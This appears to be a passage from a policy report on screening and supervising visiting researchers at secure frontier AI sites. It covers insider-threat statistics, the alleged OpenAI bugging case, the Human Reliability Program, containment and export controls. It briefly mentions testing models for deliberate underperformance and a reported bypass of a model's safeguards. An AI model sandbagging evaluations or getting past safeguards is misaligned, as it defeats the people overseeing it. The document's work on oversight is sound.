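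When people decide to betray an employer matters more to a secure site than why they do. Suppose only a quarter of the permanent staff who eventually betray a developer intend to when they apply. A perfect check at entry would then prevent a quarter of those betrayals, and one that catches 80% of hostile applicants would prevent a fifth. The share should be higher for researchers who visit for six weeks, because they have little time to change their minds or fall into debt after the check, so entry screening may be more useful for them than for permanent staff. This advantage doesn't extend to what visitors remember, which they could sell years later.

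### The anthrax letters

In autumn 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Advocates of stricter screening for scientists cite this attack more than any other case, because the FBI eventually blamed a government researcher.

Investigators of the 2001 anthrax letters first focused on the wrong man, Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. In 2002 the attorney general publicly called him a "person of interest", and he lost his job. In 2008 the government settled his lawsuit for about $5.8 million and said that he had not been involved. This was a criminal investigation, so it is weak evidence about the error rate of routine vetting, but it shows how much a false positive can harm an honest scientist.

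In 2008 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who had worked on anthrax vaccines at Fort Detrick since 1980, had sent the 2001 anthrax letters. He died by suicide that July, as prosecutors prepared charges, so no court has tested the case against him. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores in the letters came from.

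If the FBI was right, Ivins's case supports both sides of the argument about screening. A panel of mostly medical experts later reviewed his psychiatric records under a court's authority. It concluded that his history should have barred him from a clearance, and that the Army could have discovered this by reading records he had agreed to let it see. But the panel was looking back at one man it believed to be a murderer. An official who read the same kind of record for every scientist at the laboratory would have found many people who had sought treatment and would never hurt anyone.

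Ivins kept his access to dangerous pathogens until late 2007, more than four years after the FBI's records check began, so he presumably passed it.

*Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009), a National Research Council review of the whole system, recommended keeping the FBI's check and giving people who fail it a fuller appeal that considers their circumstances as well as factual mistakes. The committee did not expect more elaborate screening to identify the rare scientist who would misuse a pathogen. It put more trust in laboratories where people know one another, notice when a colleague is in difficulty and feel able to say so. This advice is hard to apply at a secure site with short-term visitors, because nobody there would have known a visiting researcher long enough to notice a change in her, although her supervisor at her home institution might.

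### The arrest at OpenAI

FBI agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi citizen, on 9 October 2026. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept private conversations. He has pleaded not guilty, and the following account of his conduct consists of allegations.

According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the accused employee joined the company in July 2025. On about 30 September 2026, staff found a recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI believes it was installed two days earlier. Security cameras showed him near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to attend meetings there. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) adds that,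 from 24 September, he allegedly used his wife's chatbot account to ask about building and encrypting audio recorders. The FBI says he returned on 5 October and looked behind the television, but the device was gone.

Prosecutors later broadened their claims, alleging in an October filing that the engineer had been in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family and was preparing to leave the country, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *FBI weighs espionage charges against OpenAI engineer over Saudi ties* reports his lawyers' answers to parts of the filing. They said that the Saudi military official who bought plane tickets for the engineer's wife and baby was her brother-in-law and used no military funds, and that the engineer often books one-way flights. Investigators have since found dozens of meeting recordings,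 some with AI-generated transcripts, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). OpenAI said in October that it had no sign that he had taken model weights, source code or customer data.

The former OpenAI engineer faces one count, which carries up to five years in prison, and is not charged with espionage. His trial is due to start on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). On 24 November a magistrate judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," the judge said (The Jerusalem Post, *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*). He was to pay half the bond himself, and three friends guaranteed the rest (AFP, 2026, *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case*). The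 next day prosecutors asked a court to return him to jail as a flight risk, and a judge was due to hear the request on 3 December (KQED, 2026, *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*). His lawyer says he is complying with the terms of his release.

If the allegations are true, screening in July 2025 probably would not have revealed a plan to record executives.

- **Identity, degrees and past jobs.** He had reportedly graduated from MIT, spent five years at Meta and just completed a degree at Berkeley. A check of these would have strengthened his application.
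- **Criminal and immigration records.** The public allegations start in 2025, and he is a lawful permanent resident. The FBI's fixed list for pathogen work would not have barred him for his nationality either, because Saudi Arabia is not on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism.
- **Export law.** A permanent resident is not a foreign person under that law. A company that screened only foreign persons would have skipped him.
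- **Questions about foreign contacts.** These might have brought up a relative by marriage in the Saudi armed forces, if the connection existed then and he mentioned it. Honest researchers from many countries have ties like that.
- **Intelligence files.** Prosecutors date his messages with the royal to 2025 and 2026, so a few may have come before he was hired. Only an agency already watching the royal could have seen them. The message in which the royal allegedly told him that Saudi Arabia needed him more than America did came in May 2026, ten months after he started.

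A general rule that staff need US clearances would have kept him out because he is not a citizen, but it would have revealed nothing about his intentions. It would also have excluded every other permanent resident in the company. If a jury acquits him, rejecting him for his Saudi connections would have meant rejecting an innocent engineer.

The alleged preparations took place in a single week, fourteen months after he was hired. The company's security team found the device during a physical sweep of the room, a control that can catch people whose records were clean when they were hired.

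### Deterring, detecting and excluding

Officials defend screening on three grounds, which need different evidence and lead to different systems.

Screening may well deter people from applying or from misbehaving, but the evidence is indirect. The National Research Council judged that polygraph tests probably discourage some bad applicants and draw out some confessions. It also found no evidence that people confess more readily to a real polygraph than to a dummy machine they believe is real. Deterrence depends on what applicants believe, so a check that everyone knows to be weak will lose its effect. Deterrence would also do little against a foreign intelligence service, which can study the published rules and choose a candidate who satisfies them. Screening can discourage trustworthy people too. The council warned that polygraph policies might drive away staff with scarce skills, and a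 researcher with a history of depression or a brother in Shanghai might decide that working at a secure site isn't worth the questioning.

The claim that screening detects people who intend harm is the weakest of the three. A polygraph scored strictly enough to catch most spies also fails hundreds of honest employees for each spy it catches, and the spies Ames and Montes passed the tests they took. Background investigations may be better, particularly when an agency already has information about someone, but there is no published figure for how many hostile applicants they find.

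There is good evidence that screening keeps out obvious risks, if "obvious" means already on record. Officials can find a stolen identity, an invented degree, an outstanding arrest warrant or, as the Ivins panel suggested, a medical history that nobody had read. These checks are fairly cheap and lead to few refusals, but they will miss careful spies and employees who become disloyal after they are cleared.

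The danger is that a site will turn people away and believe it has detected the hostile ones. The National Research Council was particularly concerned about officials who treat a passed test as proof of loyalty and then relax other precautions. The strict test reduces the risk from each admitted visitor by a factor of 4.2. If the site's operators felt safe enough to loosen their controls, and a hostile visitor became five times as likely to succeed, the site would be less secure than if it had never screened anyone.

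## Supervision after entry, and how far it can replace vetting

Site operators might loosen some controls once they have screened their visitors. These controls belong to an insider-risk programme. INSA, an American association for the intelligence and defence sector, uses the term for policies and practices that detect, assess and reduce threats from people with legitimate access, whether those people act from malice, make a mistake or have a password stolen. Under such a programme, operators monitor a researcher's conduct and limit her opportunities to do harm, which offers some protection even if the people who vetted her misjudged her character from her past.

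*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) distinguishes measures taken before trusting someone from measures taken afterwards, and adds foundations such as leadership and workplace culture that support both. Paul Martin used to run the British government's protective security authority, and the paper is mostly about what his field can teach people who guard against misbehaving AI systems. Martin and Mercer find that most known insiders turned after they joined, which matches the research on American spies and is a strong reason to spend money on supervision. They also call the evidence on insider risk "flimsy" and say practitioners still struggle to find reliable warning signs.

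A 2011 executive order required US agencies that handle classified information to run insider-threat programmes, and minimum standards followed in 2012, according to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission filing. Running one properly takes money, and HSToday reports that the GAO found the Department of Energy had not worked out what staff, funds and technology its programme needed. The GAO also found that the department's budget had no dedicated funding for this work at the contractor-run sites that build and study nuclear weapons. The order does not cover a company's unclassified model weights.

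### The parts of a programme

Continuous vetting, the automated record checks that US clearance holders now undergo, is the form of supervision most like an entry check. Someone has to check whether each alert concerns the right person and whether it matters. The method suits permanent staff better than visitors. If a researcher ran into debt in the second week of a six-week stay, the lender would probably not report it before she left, and the checks may not have access to records in her home country.

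Some facts are not recorded in any database, so people must report them. Holders of US clearances, for example, have to declare close relationships with foreign nationals and get approval for private trips abroad. Dishonest people will leave things out, so the duty is more useful for honest ones. It gives them an official to ask when they are unsure what to make of an approach, such as a stranger at a conference offering a generous consulting fee.

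Escorts and the two-person rule limit what someone can do while she is inside. An escort stays with a visitor and watches her work. The two-person rule requires two authorised people to be present for a sensitive act, or to approve it beforehand. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* combines them. Only staff at the top sensitivity level may enter the protected areas unescorted, and even they must go in pairs. Everyone else must be escorted throughout by someone at that level, and the site logs everything they do. Any operation on the weights needs two approvals, at least one of them from a top-level custodian.

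The draft also caps how fast data can leave the isolated systems that hold the weights, using a physical limit on the connection that is intended to hold even if other defences fail. At an illustrative one megabit per second, copying out a two-terabyte model would take about six months. A site would still need searches and output checks for anything people carry out by hand.

Access should end when the work does. Martin and Mercer observe that employees tend to accumulate permissions because nobody cancels the old ones when they change jobs, and that some insiders continue to do harm after they leave. Staff can easily prevent this with a visitor because they know her last day in advance and can set her badge and logins to expire then, though removing her early on suspicion is harder.

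### The Human Reliability Program

The US Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program is probably the fullest public example of supervision after entry. It covers people who could steal, damage or misuse nuclear weapons and their materials. The department created it by merging two older schemes in a 2004 rule, *Human Reliability Program* (2004). The current rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program*, applies to people whose posts give access to the most sensitive quantities of plutonium and enriched uranium, people who work on, guard or transport nuclear explosives, and people who know the weak points in the protection of those transports. A site's manager can nominate further posts.

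Everyone in the programme must already hold a Q clearance, which allows access up to Top Secret, so the supervision adds to vetting rather than replacing it. Programme officials may also refuse someone over a concern that clearance adjudicators had resolved in the applicant's favour. Each participant then goes through further checks.

| Check | Who carries it out | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisory review | Her own supervisor, from personal knowledge | At entry, then yearly |
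| Medical assessment, with a psychological interview | A designated doctor and psychologist | At entry, then yearly; a written psychological test at entry and every third year |
| Drug and alcohol tests | Testing staff, without warning | At entry, then at least once every 12 months |
| Management evaluation | An official who reads the results of the other three | At entry, then yearly |
| Security file review | A personnel security specialist | At entry, then yearly |

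Some posts also need a counterintelligence evaluation, which may include a polygraph. The evaluation used to be a general requirement, according to the Department of Energy's *What Is the HRP?*, but each site now chooses which posts need it. Between reviews, participants must tell the programme's medical staff about any condition that needs treatment or medication, and report worrying behaviour in a colleague. Anyone who has been off sick for five days in a row sees a programme doctor or psychologist before returning to normal duties.

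A supervisor who reasonably believes that someone is unreliable must take her off the work at once, bar her from the material even under escort, and tell the responsible official within 24 hours. She receives written notice within five business days. Officials can then reinstate her, keep her off the work while they resolve the concern, or move to revoke her certification. The removal is not a finding that she is unfit, and it is not in itself a reason to cut her pay. This is a sensible way to handle false positives. A supervisor can reasonably act on weaker evidence when a mistake would put an honest employee on other duties for a few weeks rather than end her career.

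The programme is fairly small, with around 11,000 participants. The Department of Energy's *Supporting Statement for the Human Reliability Program*, a paperwork filing with figures from 2022, lists 41,365 forms a year from contractors' staff. At about four forms each, that implies some 10,300 people, and federal employees make up another 5–10% of participants. An earlier filing, the *Human Reliability Program Burden Hours Report*, estimated 10,340 certifications for 2009, so the programme's size has hardly changed.

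It is much harder to find out how many participants lose their certification, even temporarily. When inspectors examined the programme's guard force at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, nobody there kept a complete list of removals, and individual files often lacked the reasons. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Allegations of Mismanagement of the Human Reliability Program* (2017) also found that two employees kept doing sensitive work for up to six days after an official had decided to remove them, because his signed letter was slow to reach the contractor who restricted access. Six days would be a seventh of a six-week research visit. The department rewrote the rule in 2018, and it now includes the deadline for written notice that the inspectors had found missing.

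A short-term visitor would leave before a yearly review was due, but the programme already has a rule for temporary assignments. Someone sent to another weapons site remains certified by her home site, and the host only has to verify this and give her local instruction. An accredited pool of safety researchers could work similarly if university supervisors carried out the reviews. However, few supervisors would want to report on a colleague's drinking or mood, and many universities would refuse to ask them to.

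### How supervision has failed

In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan (2014) drew lessons for people who run nuclear sites from failures by armies, intelligence agencies, banks and bodyguards. They report that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. One of their ten lessons is that managers trust background checks too much, partly because even an honest employee will act to protect her family if it is threatened.

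The 2004 Northern Bank robbery in Northern Ireland shows the limits of the two-person rule. The bank's vault opened only if two managers worked together. Thieves held the families of two managers hostage, forced both men to help, and took £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers as a willing participant, but a court acquitted him.

Pairing people works best when their failings are unrelated. If one custodian in a thousand were corrupt and pairs were chosen at random, both members would be corrupt in about one pair in a million. That estimate doesn't hold if two friends ask to work together or one gang threatens both families. Bunn and Sagan cite a database covering guarded sites outside the nuclear industry, in which conspiracies made up about a tenth of insider crimes and guards committed 41% of insider thefts. Yet none of the nuclear security experts in a survey rated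 a group of insiders as a highly credible threat. The SL5 draft includes a standard precaution, rotating the people who approve each other's actions.

Colleagues also fail to report what they see. Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008 and warned fellow union members to "look out" if a holy war came. Apparently none of them reported him, although the rules required it, and in 2010 he was under arrest in Yemen over alleged links to al-Qaeda. Major Nidal Hasan defended suicide bombing to his colleagues for years before he shot and killed 13 people at the Fort Hood army base in 2009, yet his official evaluations were all positive. Removing an officer was slow and troublesome, and his superiors knew that he would soon be someone else's responsibility. A host whose visitors all leave within weeks would also be tempted to let concerns pass.

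In a study of computer sabotage by insiders, 97% of the saboteurs had worried a supervisor or colleague beforehand, and 92% of the attacks followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal or a dispute. Like the research on spies, the study leaves out harmless employees, so a manager can't use these figures to judge how seriously to take one complaint. The figures do support a cheaper remedy, since Bunn and Sagan recommend handling grievances fairly and stopping bosses from bullying staff.

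Too many alarms can be as bad as too few. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at the Y-12 weapons complex in Tennessee and reached a building that stored bomb-grade uranium. A new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had stopped checking them. Bunn and Sagan also quote one expert's guess that at least 30% of security rules in any large organisation are pointless or counterproductive. A site that logged every keystroke of every visitor could easily end up with more alerts than anyone would read.

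### Could containment make vetting unnecessary?

If supervision and physical barriers were strong enough, a site might safely admit almost any competent researcher. The proposal from Palisade Research and Oxford leans toward this view.

1. Nothing can leave the site without its operators' approval.
2. A visitor cannot alter anything in a way that does harm.
3. What she remembers afterwards is worth little.
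4. Therefore a hostile visitor could do little damage, and finding out whether she is hostile is hardly worth the trouble.

The expected loss from a visitor is the chance that she is hostile, times the chance that she would succeed if she were, times the damage she would do. Vetting lowers the chance of admitting a hostile visitor, and containment lowers the chance that such a visitor succeeds, so each is worth less where the other is already strong.

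Under the Energy Department's rule, before nominating a post for the Human Reliability Program, a manager must consider whether tighter physical or administrative controls would make the nomination unnecessary, and must adopt them if practicable. But people in such posts may still need clearances, and the programme mainly protects plutonium, uranium and warheads, which, unlike information, cannot be memorised.

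Suppose the postdoctoral researcher testing a model for deliberate underperformance sees a document on its training and learns that the developer made a large gain by changing the order of the training data. She then goes home without having written anything down.

Supervision cannot guarantee that nothing leaves the site. Limiting the network connection and searching researchers at the door would stop the weights, but a researcher can still remember a one-sentence idea and take it with her. Some written material must also leave if the site is to produce research, and reviewers will sometimes release too much.

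A researcher who only reads activations may well be right that she can alter nothing harmful, and a site could give a researcher who needed to change the model a separate copy and delete it afterwards. Neither measure stops a researcher from remembering what she saw. Containment also cannot prevent a hostile or careless evaluator from reporting that a dangerous model is safe, though a second researcher who repeats the experiment might catch the false finding.

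The central question is how much a visitor's memory is worth. It may be worth little, because a visitor on a narrow project sees far less than an employee, ideas in the field go out of date quickly, and staff who know much more regularly leave for rival companies. However, the SL5 draft's list of assets to protect includes research and software that would help an adversary build a comparable model. The draft would also vary a building's construction according to whether the theft of methods is a concern.

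In the earlier screening example, at a site whose controls stop 99% of thefts, the strict test prevented $5,000 of loss for each honest researcher refused. If every hostile visitor also goes home remembering a method worth $5 million, the benefit rises to about $30,000 per honest refusal, roughly what someone on $260,000 a year earns in six weeks. Refusing an honest researcher might then be worth it to the developer. Five-sixths of the benefit comes from protecting the remembered method, which containment cannot do.

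Even this overstates the case for vetting, because it assumes that she was already hostile when she applied. The need-to-know rule limits the damage even if she turned later. Her project required activations and perhaps some test reports, but not the training document. If the site's staff had withheld that document, her intentions would have mattered much less.

The argument also leaves out the people who escort visitors, approve transfers, review notes and guard the door. They can defeat the barriers, which is why the guards at Oak Ridge are in the Human Reliability Program. Strong containment would therefore shift the deepest vetting to a small permanent staff, but it could not justify light checks on a visitor who can read widely about how the developer trains its models.

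### What observation costs the research

On a natural reading of the SL5 draft's rules, a lone visiting researcher would have two top-level staff with her whenever she was in the protected area. Over six weeks of 40 hours, this would take 480 hours of staff time. If a developer had 20 such staff, in line with the low tens that some of RAND's experts recommended, they would spend a tenth of their working time in those weeks escorting one visitor. Several visitors could share a room and a pair of escorts, but only if each were allowed to see the others' work.

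The reporting duties also have a drawback. A participant in the Human Reliability Program who needs treatment for depression must tell a doctor who can recommend taking her off the job. This may get some people help sooner but deter others from seeking treatment. The requirement is perhaps justified at a weapons site, but it looks excessive for a visitor who reads activations through an interface.

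Constant observation is most troubling when the visiting researcher is there to evaluate the developer. A developer that logs everything she does can see which tests she runs, what she suspects before she has evidence, and which lines of enquiry she drops. It could prepare a rebuttal before she writes her report, or train the model out of the behaviour she is measuring without fixing the cause. She might also avoid an awkward experiment if a company employee is sitting beside her. These dangers are plausible more than documented, but they would undermine the independence that is the reason for admitting her.

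A site could monitor visitors for security without inspecting their research. Its routine logs could record which files a visitor opened and how much data moved, but not her questions or results. An outside body could hold the fuller record and open it only on a stated suspicion, with a second person's approval. The escorts could also work for that body. Google's pilot with a secure enclave showed that evaluators can keep their questions from a developer, at least in black-box tests. But security staff would notice some things later, and the outside body's own employees would need vetting.

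Removing a researcher from the site needs similar care. In the Human Reliability Program, a few weeks off duty does an employee little harm because her job and pay are still there afterwards. A visitor suspended for ten of her thirty working days loses a third of her project, possibly just as it was becoming inconvenient for the host. The site's rules could require the host to give written reasons to whoever commissioned the evaluation, and to restore the lost time if the suspicion proves unfounded. But the developer could still release the model on schedule in the meantime, unless a regulator could make it wait.

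## Nationality as a ground for exclusion

Nationality can keep a researcher out of a secure site in two ways. The law may forbid a developer to share a particular technology with any citizen of a particular country, whatever the individual is like. Or a researcher may be judged a risk as an individual, for example because a foreign government could put pressure on her through her parents.

Staff can apply a legal bar in minutes by reading a passport, but judging risk takes an investigation, and the result can go against a citizen. A French postdoctoral researcher whose brother works for a state-owned company in Shanghai faces little legal difficulty over her passport, but her brother's job raises a real question about risk. A Chinese colleague who has lived in America with her whole family since she was twelve could raise less concern about risk but still be legally barred if she never obtained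 permanent residence.

### Deemed exports and licences

The main legal bar in the United States comes from the Export Administration Regulations, which cover civilian technology with possible military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. A company that releases such technology to a foreign person in the United States makes a deemed export to that person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency", according to the wording quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* Foreign persons do not include U.S. permanent residents or people to whom the United States has granted asylum or refugee status.

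A developer that wants to admit a foreign researcher has four questions to answer.

1. Has BIS listed what she would see as controlled technology, and for which countries?
2. Would she actually receive it? BIS explained in 2016 that a brief look at an item, or a merely potential chance to reach it, is not necessarily a release.
3. Does an exception cover her? Nationals of partner countries can see some controlled technology without a licence.
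4. If no exception applies, will BIS grant a licence?

According to Just Security, each licence application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials use to assess the risk that the technology will pass to someone else. The developer must keep that person away from the controlled work until officials decide. They can attach conditions to an approval, such as the safeguards in a technology control plan.

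This process is hardest for Chinese nationals. No exception comparable to those for partner countries covers them, so a developer needs a licence wherever the technology is controlled for China. Under the ITAR, the State Department has a policy of denying licences for citizens of China, Iran and North Korea, and China supplies far more AI researchers than the other two. A developer also can't always tell in advance whether a model's answer will contain civilian technology or defence data. Just Security therefore expects companies to keep some employees out of tests designed to draw weapons-related answers from a model, while letting them use it for other work.

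How deep a visitor's access goes also matters. Access to the weights is probably a release of technology, according to the Harvard Law Review, but someone who sends a prompt over the internet never sees the weights. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Activations, which most visiting safety researchers would want, fall between these two cases, and BIS has published no ruling on them. An outsider with activations and gradients may be able to reconstruct parts of a model, so a cautious lawyer would probably advise treating access to them as a release.

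### The letter of 12 June 2026

The Trump administration tested the reach of these rules on Anthropic. Officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models, but the president's executive order of 2 June left the idea out because the industry objected, according to reporting that Just Security cites. Anthropic then released Fable 5, a restricted version of its more powerful Mythos 5.

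On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He required the company to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States. Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, as Reuters reported in the Miami Herald. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complains that he gave no specific details.

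A weakness in the model prompted the letter, and no employee was under suspicion. Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws and produce demonstration attacks. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including American customers, although the rule was aimed at foreigners.

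Anthropic replied that the flaws in the demonstration it had reviewed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said this should happen through a transparent process set out in statute. Two days later, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives asked the government to withdraw the order, according to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026). They argued that Chinese models were only months behind and that the order took good tools away from defenders. A congressional letter of 18 June, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), described the order as a significant new use of export controls.

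Lawyers had the narrower complaint that Lutnick's order covered every foreign national, including Canadians and Britons, although he relied partly on a provision about military intelligence users in named countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this worldwide reach unprecedented. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

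On 26 June Lutnick partly relented. According to Axios, he allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 without a licence to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign staff. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. Access to Mythos 5 now depended on a person's employer, with no vetting of the individual. A French engineer could use the model at a listed company but not at an unlisted university.

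Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, including those on deemed exports, on 30 June. Fable 5 had been offline for 18 days. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on release standards, and report malicious activity. It also trained a filter that blocks the technique in question more than 99% of the time. None of the published commitments concerns staff vetting. The episode is therefore weak evidence that foreign researchers are dangerous. Officials wanted a flawed model off the market and used export law, which sorts people by nationality, because it was available.

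### What the rules are now

No published American rule specifically bars foreign nationals from seeing frontier weights, though one existed on paper for almost two years. In January 2025 the Biden administration required licences for exporting the weights of the most advanced models, as GAO recounts. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and on 19 November 2026 it deleted the control on weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new rule is mainly about chips, and restricts data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries.

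A foreign researcher's position is still less secure than this suggests. Other material at a secure site, such as documents about advanced chips or a model's answers to questions about weapons, may be controlled technology. Lutnick also reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal", according to S&P Global (2026). He added that such letters, unlike licence decisions, don't need sign-off from other departments.

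No court has ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech dropped its case after it regained access, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* explains. A developer could lawfully admit a Canadian researcher for a six-week visit and receive a letter in the third week that bars her.

### Screening by passport and screening by place

Britain and France both screen academic researchers for the risk that sensitive knowledge will reach foreign militaries. In deciding whom to screen, Britain starts with the researcher's nationality, under its Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), while France starts with the laboratory, under its system of restricted zones (*zones à régime restrictif*).

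| | ATAS (United Kingdom) | Restricted zones (France) |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs approval | Foreign researchers and postgraduates in listed subjects, unless their nationality is exempt | Anyone who comes to work, study or do research in the zone, French citizens included |
| Who decides | The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office | The head of the institution, after a favourable opinion from the responsible ministry |
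| In force since | 2007 for students, 2021 for researchers | Early 2010s |
| Usual wait | Around 30 working days or more | Up to about two months |

The British exemptions cover the European Union, the United States, Japan and a few other allies. A Chinese or Indian computer scientist who needs a visa to do research in Britain must describe her project, past work, funding and referees. Officials then decide whether her research could help a foreign weapons programme. The listed subjects include artificial intelligence. The Guardian reported in 2023 that officials had refused 13 applicants in 2016, 128 in 2020 and 1,104 in 2022. The government widened the scheme's scope over that period, so the increase does not measure growth in the threat.

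ATAS is less crude than a ban, because most applicants from non-exempt countries can still get a certificate. But American and British citizens never go through it, whatever their circumstances, whereas the French system examines them too. Under the French system everyone waits, including people whom nobody has reason to doubt, and a researcher who is refused may learn little about why. The system exempts no nationality, but it does not guarantee equal treatment, because officials can still weigh a researcher's nationality when they form their opinion.

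The French approach fits a secure site better. The site is dangerous because of the model inside, which a thief of any nationality could copy. Applying the same check to every visitor also removes the incentive for a foreign intelligence service to send someone with an exempt passport.

### The case for exclusion

Someone who wants to bar citizens of rival states from frontier weights can argue as follows.

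1. Some states can compel their citizens to help their intelligence services.
2. Outsiders can rarely detect such compulsion, because the person may be honest until the day an official calls.
3. Once someone has stolen the weights, nobody can get them back.
4. Therefore a secure site should not admit citizens of those states.

Both Chinese law and evidence from prosecutions support the first premise. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges citizens and organisations to support state intelligence work. Legal scholars disagree about how much the wording adds, and some point out that Chinese officials hardly need a statute to put pressure on people. In 2023 a New York jury convicted three men over a campaign to force a former Chinese official living in New Jersey to return to China. Those behind the campaign had flown his 82-year-old father from China to deliver the threat.

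That case supports the premise about pressure but weakens the inference to the conclusion. The campaign worked through the target's father, and it would have worked equally well if the target had been an American citizen. A researcher is exposed when someone or something she cares about is within a government's reach. Citizenship partly overlaps with this, since a citizen may want to move back and will probably visit, and officials may then stop her from leaving. But many citizens have few ties to the country, and many people who have given up their citizenship still have strong ones.

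The premise about detection is sound, but it applies just as well to a citizen who takes a bribe after she is admitted. The permanence of a theft is a reason to build strong controls at the site, whatever the thief's nationality. Neither point justifies excluding foreigners in particular unless they are much more likely to steal.

Barring a whole nationality is a screening test that flags every member of the group. If 1 in 500 of them would betray the site, the bar turns away 499 honest researchers for each hostile one. The strict polygraph in the National Research Council's example turned away about 200 honest people for each hostile one, even though only 1 in 1,000 of those tested was hostile. To match that ratio, about 1 in 200 of the barred group would have to be hostile. At the well-contained site described earlier, a hostile visitor would cost the developer about $6 million on average,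 mostly through what the visitor remembered. If 1 in 500 were hostile, preventing that loss would be worth about $12,000 for each honest person refused, less than half the strict test's benefit per refusal.

Supporters of a bar can reply that the comparison is too generous to the polygraph, which would miss anyone who becomes a spy after passing it, whereas a bar would exclude that person. They can also reply that nobody knows the true rate, which could be far above 1 in 200 for a post that a foreign service has targeted. Both replies are fair, but the second also weakens the case for a bar, because a service that can choose its candidate will choose one whom the bar does not cover.

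### Researchers a bar would exclude

One objection to a bar based on nationality is that it would lose talent. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University found that 70% of leading US-based researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated in 2023. Just Security, citing the think tank MacroPolo, reports that 38% of conference authors in 2024 had a first degree from China, up from 29% five years earlier. But the tracker MacroPolo published in 2024 used papers from the 2022 NeurIPS conference, and its 38% figure covered only top researchers working at American institutions. In that group, 37% had American first degrees.

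None of these counts records citizenship, and companies do not publish the nationalities of their staff, so the number of people a bar would exclude is unknown. A bar on all foreign nationals, like the one in June, would exclude far more people than a bar on citizens of two or three countries.

A second objection is that citizens spy too. In Herbig's count, 65% of American spies were native born, so a site that admitted only native-born citizens would still be open to the group that produced most of the spies. Foreign-born citizens were nevertheless overrepresented, since they made up a third of the spies but fewer than one in ten adult citizens when the study appeared. Part of this excess may exist because investigators look harder at immigrants. A rule that excluded only non-citizens would have admitted these foreign-born spies, because they were already American citizens.

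The best AI examples also give mixed support for excluding researchers by nationality. Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer whom a jury convicted on 14 counts in January 2026, is a Chinese national (Splice Today). The OpenAI engineer accused of planting a recorder is a permanent resident, outside the reach of export law, and had lived in the United States for more than a decade, according to *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026).

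Exclusion may also send able people to work for rivals. The classic case is Qian Xuesen, who helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Officials revoked his clearance in 1950 on suspicion of communist links, and in 1955 they let him leave for China, where he led the missile programme. His case shows how large the loss can be, but he was unusually gifted, and a single case is little evidence of how often such losses happen.

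### Scientists after the China Initiative

The best evidence on frequency comes from the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that ran from November 2018 to February 2022 and was meant to find economic spies working for China. Many of its cases against academics instead concerned undisclosed Chinese funding or posts, and several collapsed. Prosecutors dropped all charges against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, a year after his arrest.

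In *Caught in the Crossfire*, published in the journal PNAS in 2023, Xie, Lin and colleagues measured the programme's effects by surveying 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin who held tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities. The survey ran from December 2021 to March 2022. The researchers also used the institutional addresses on more than 200 million scientific papers to track who had moved from the United States to China.

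| Response | Share of scientists |
|---|---|
| Wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology | 89% |
| Did not feel safe as an academic researcher | 72% |
| Worried about collaborating with China | 65% |
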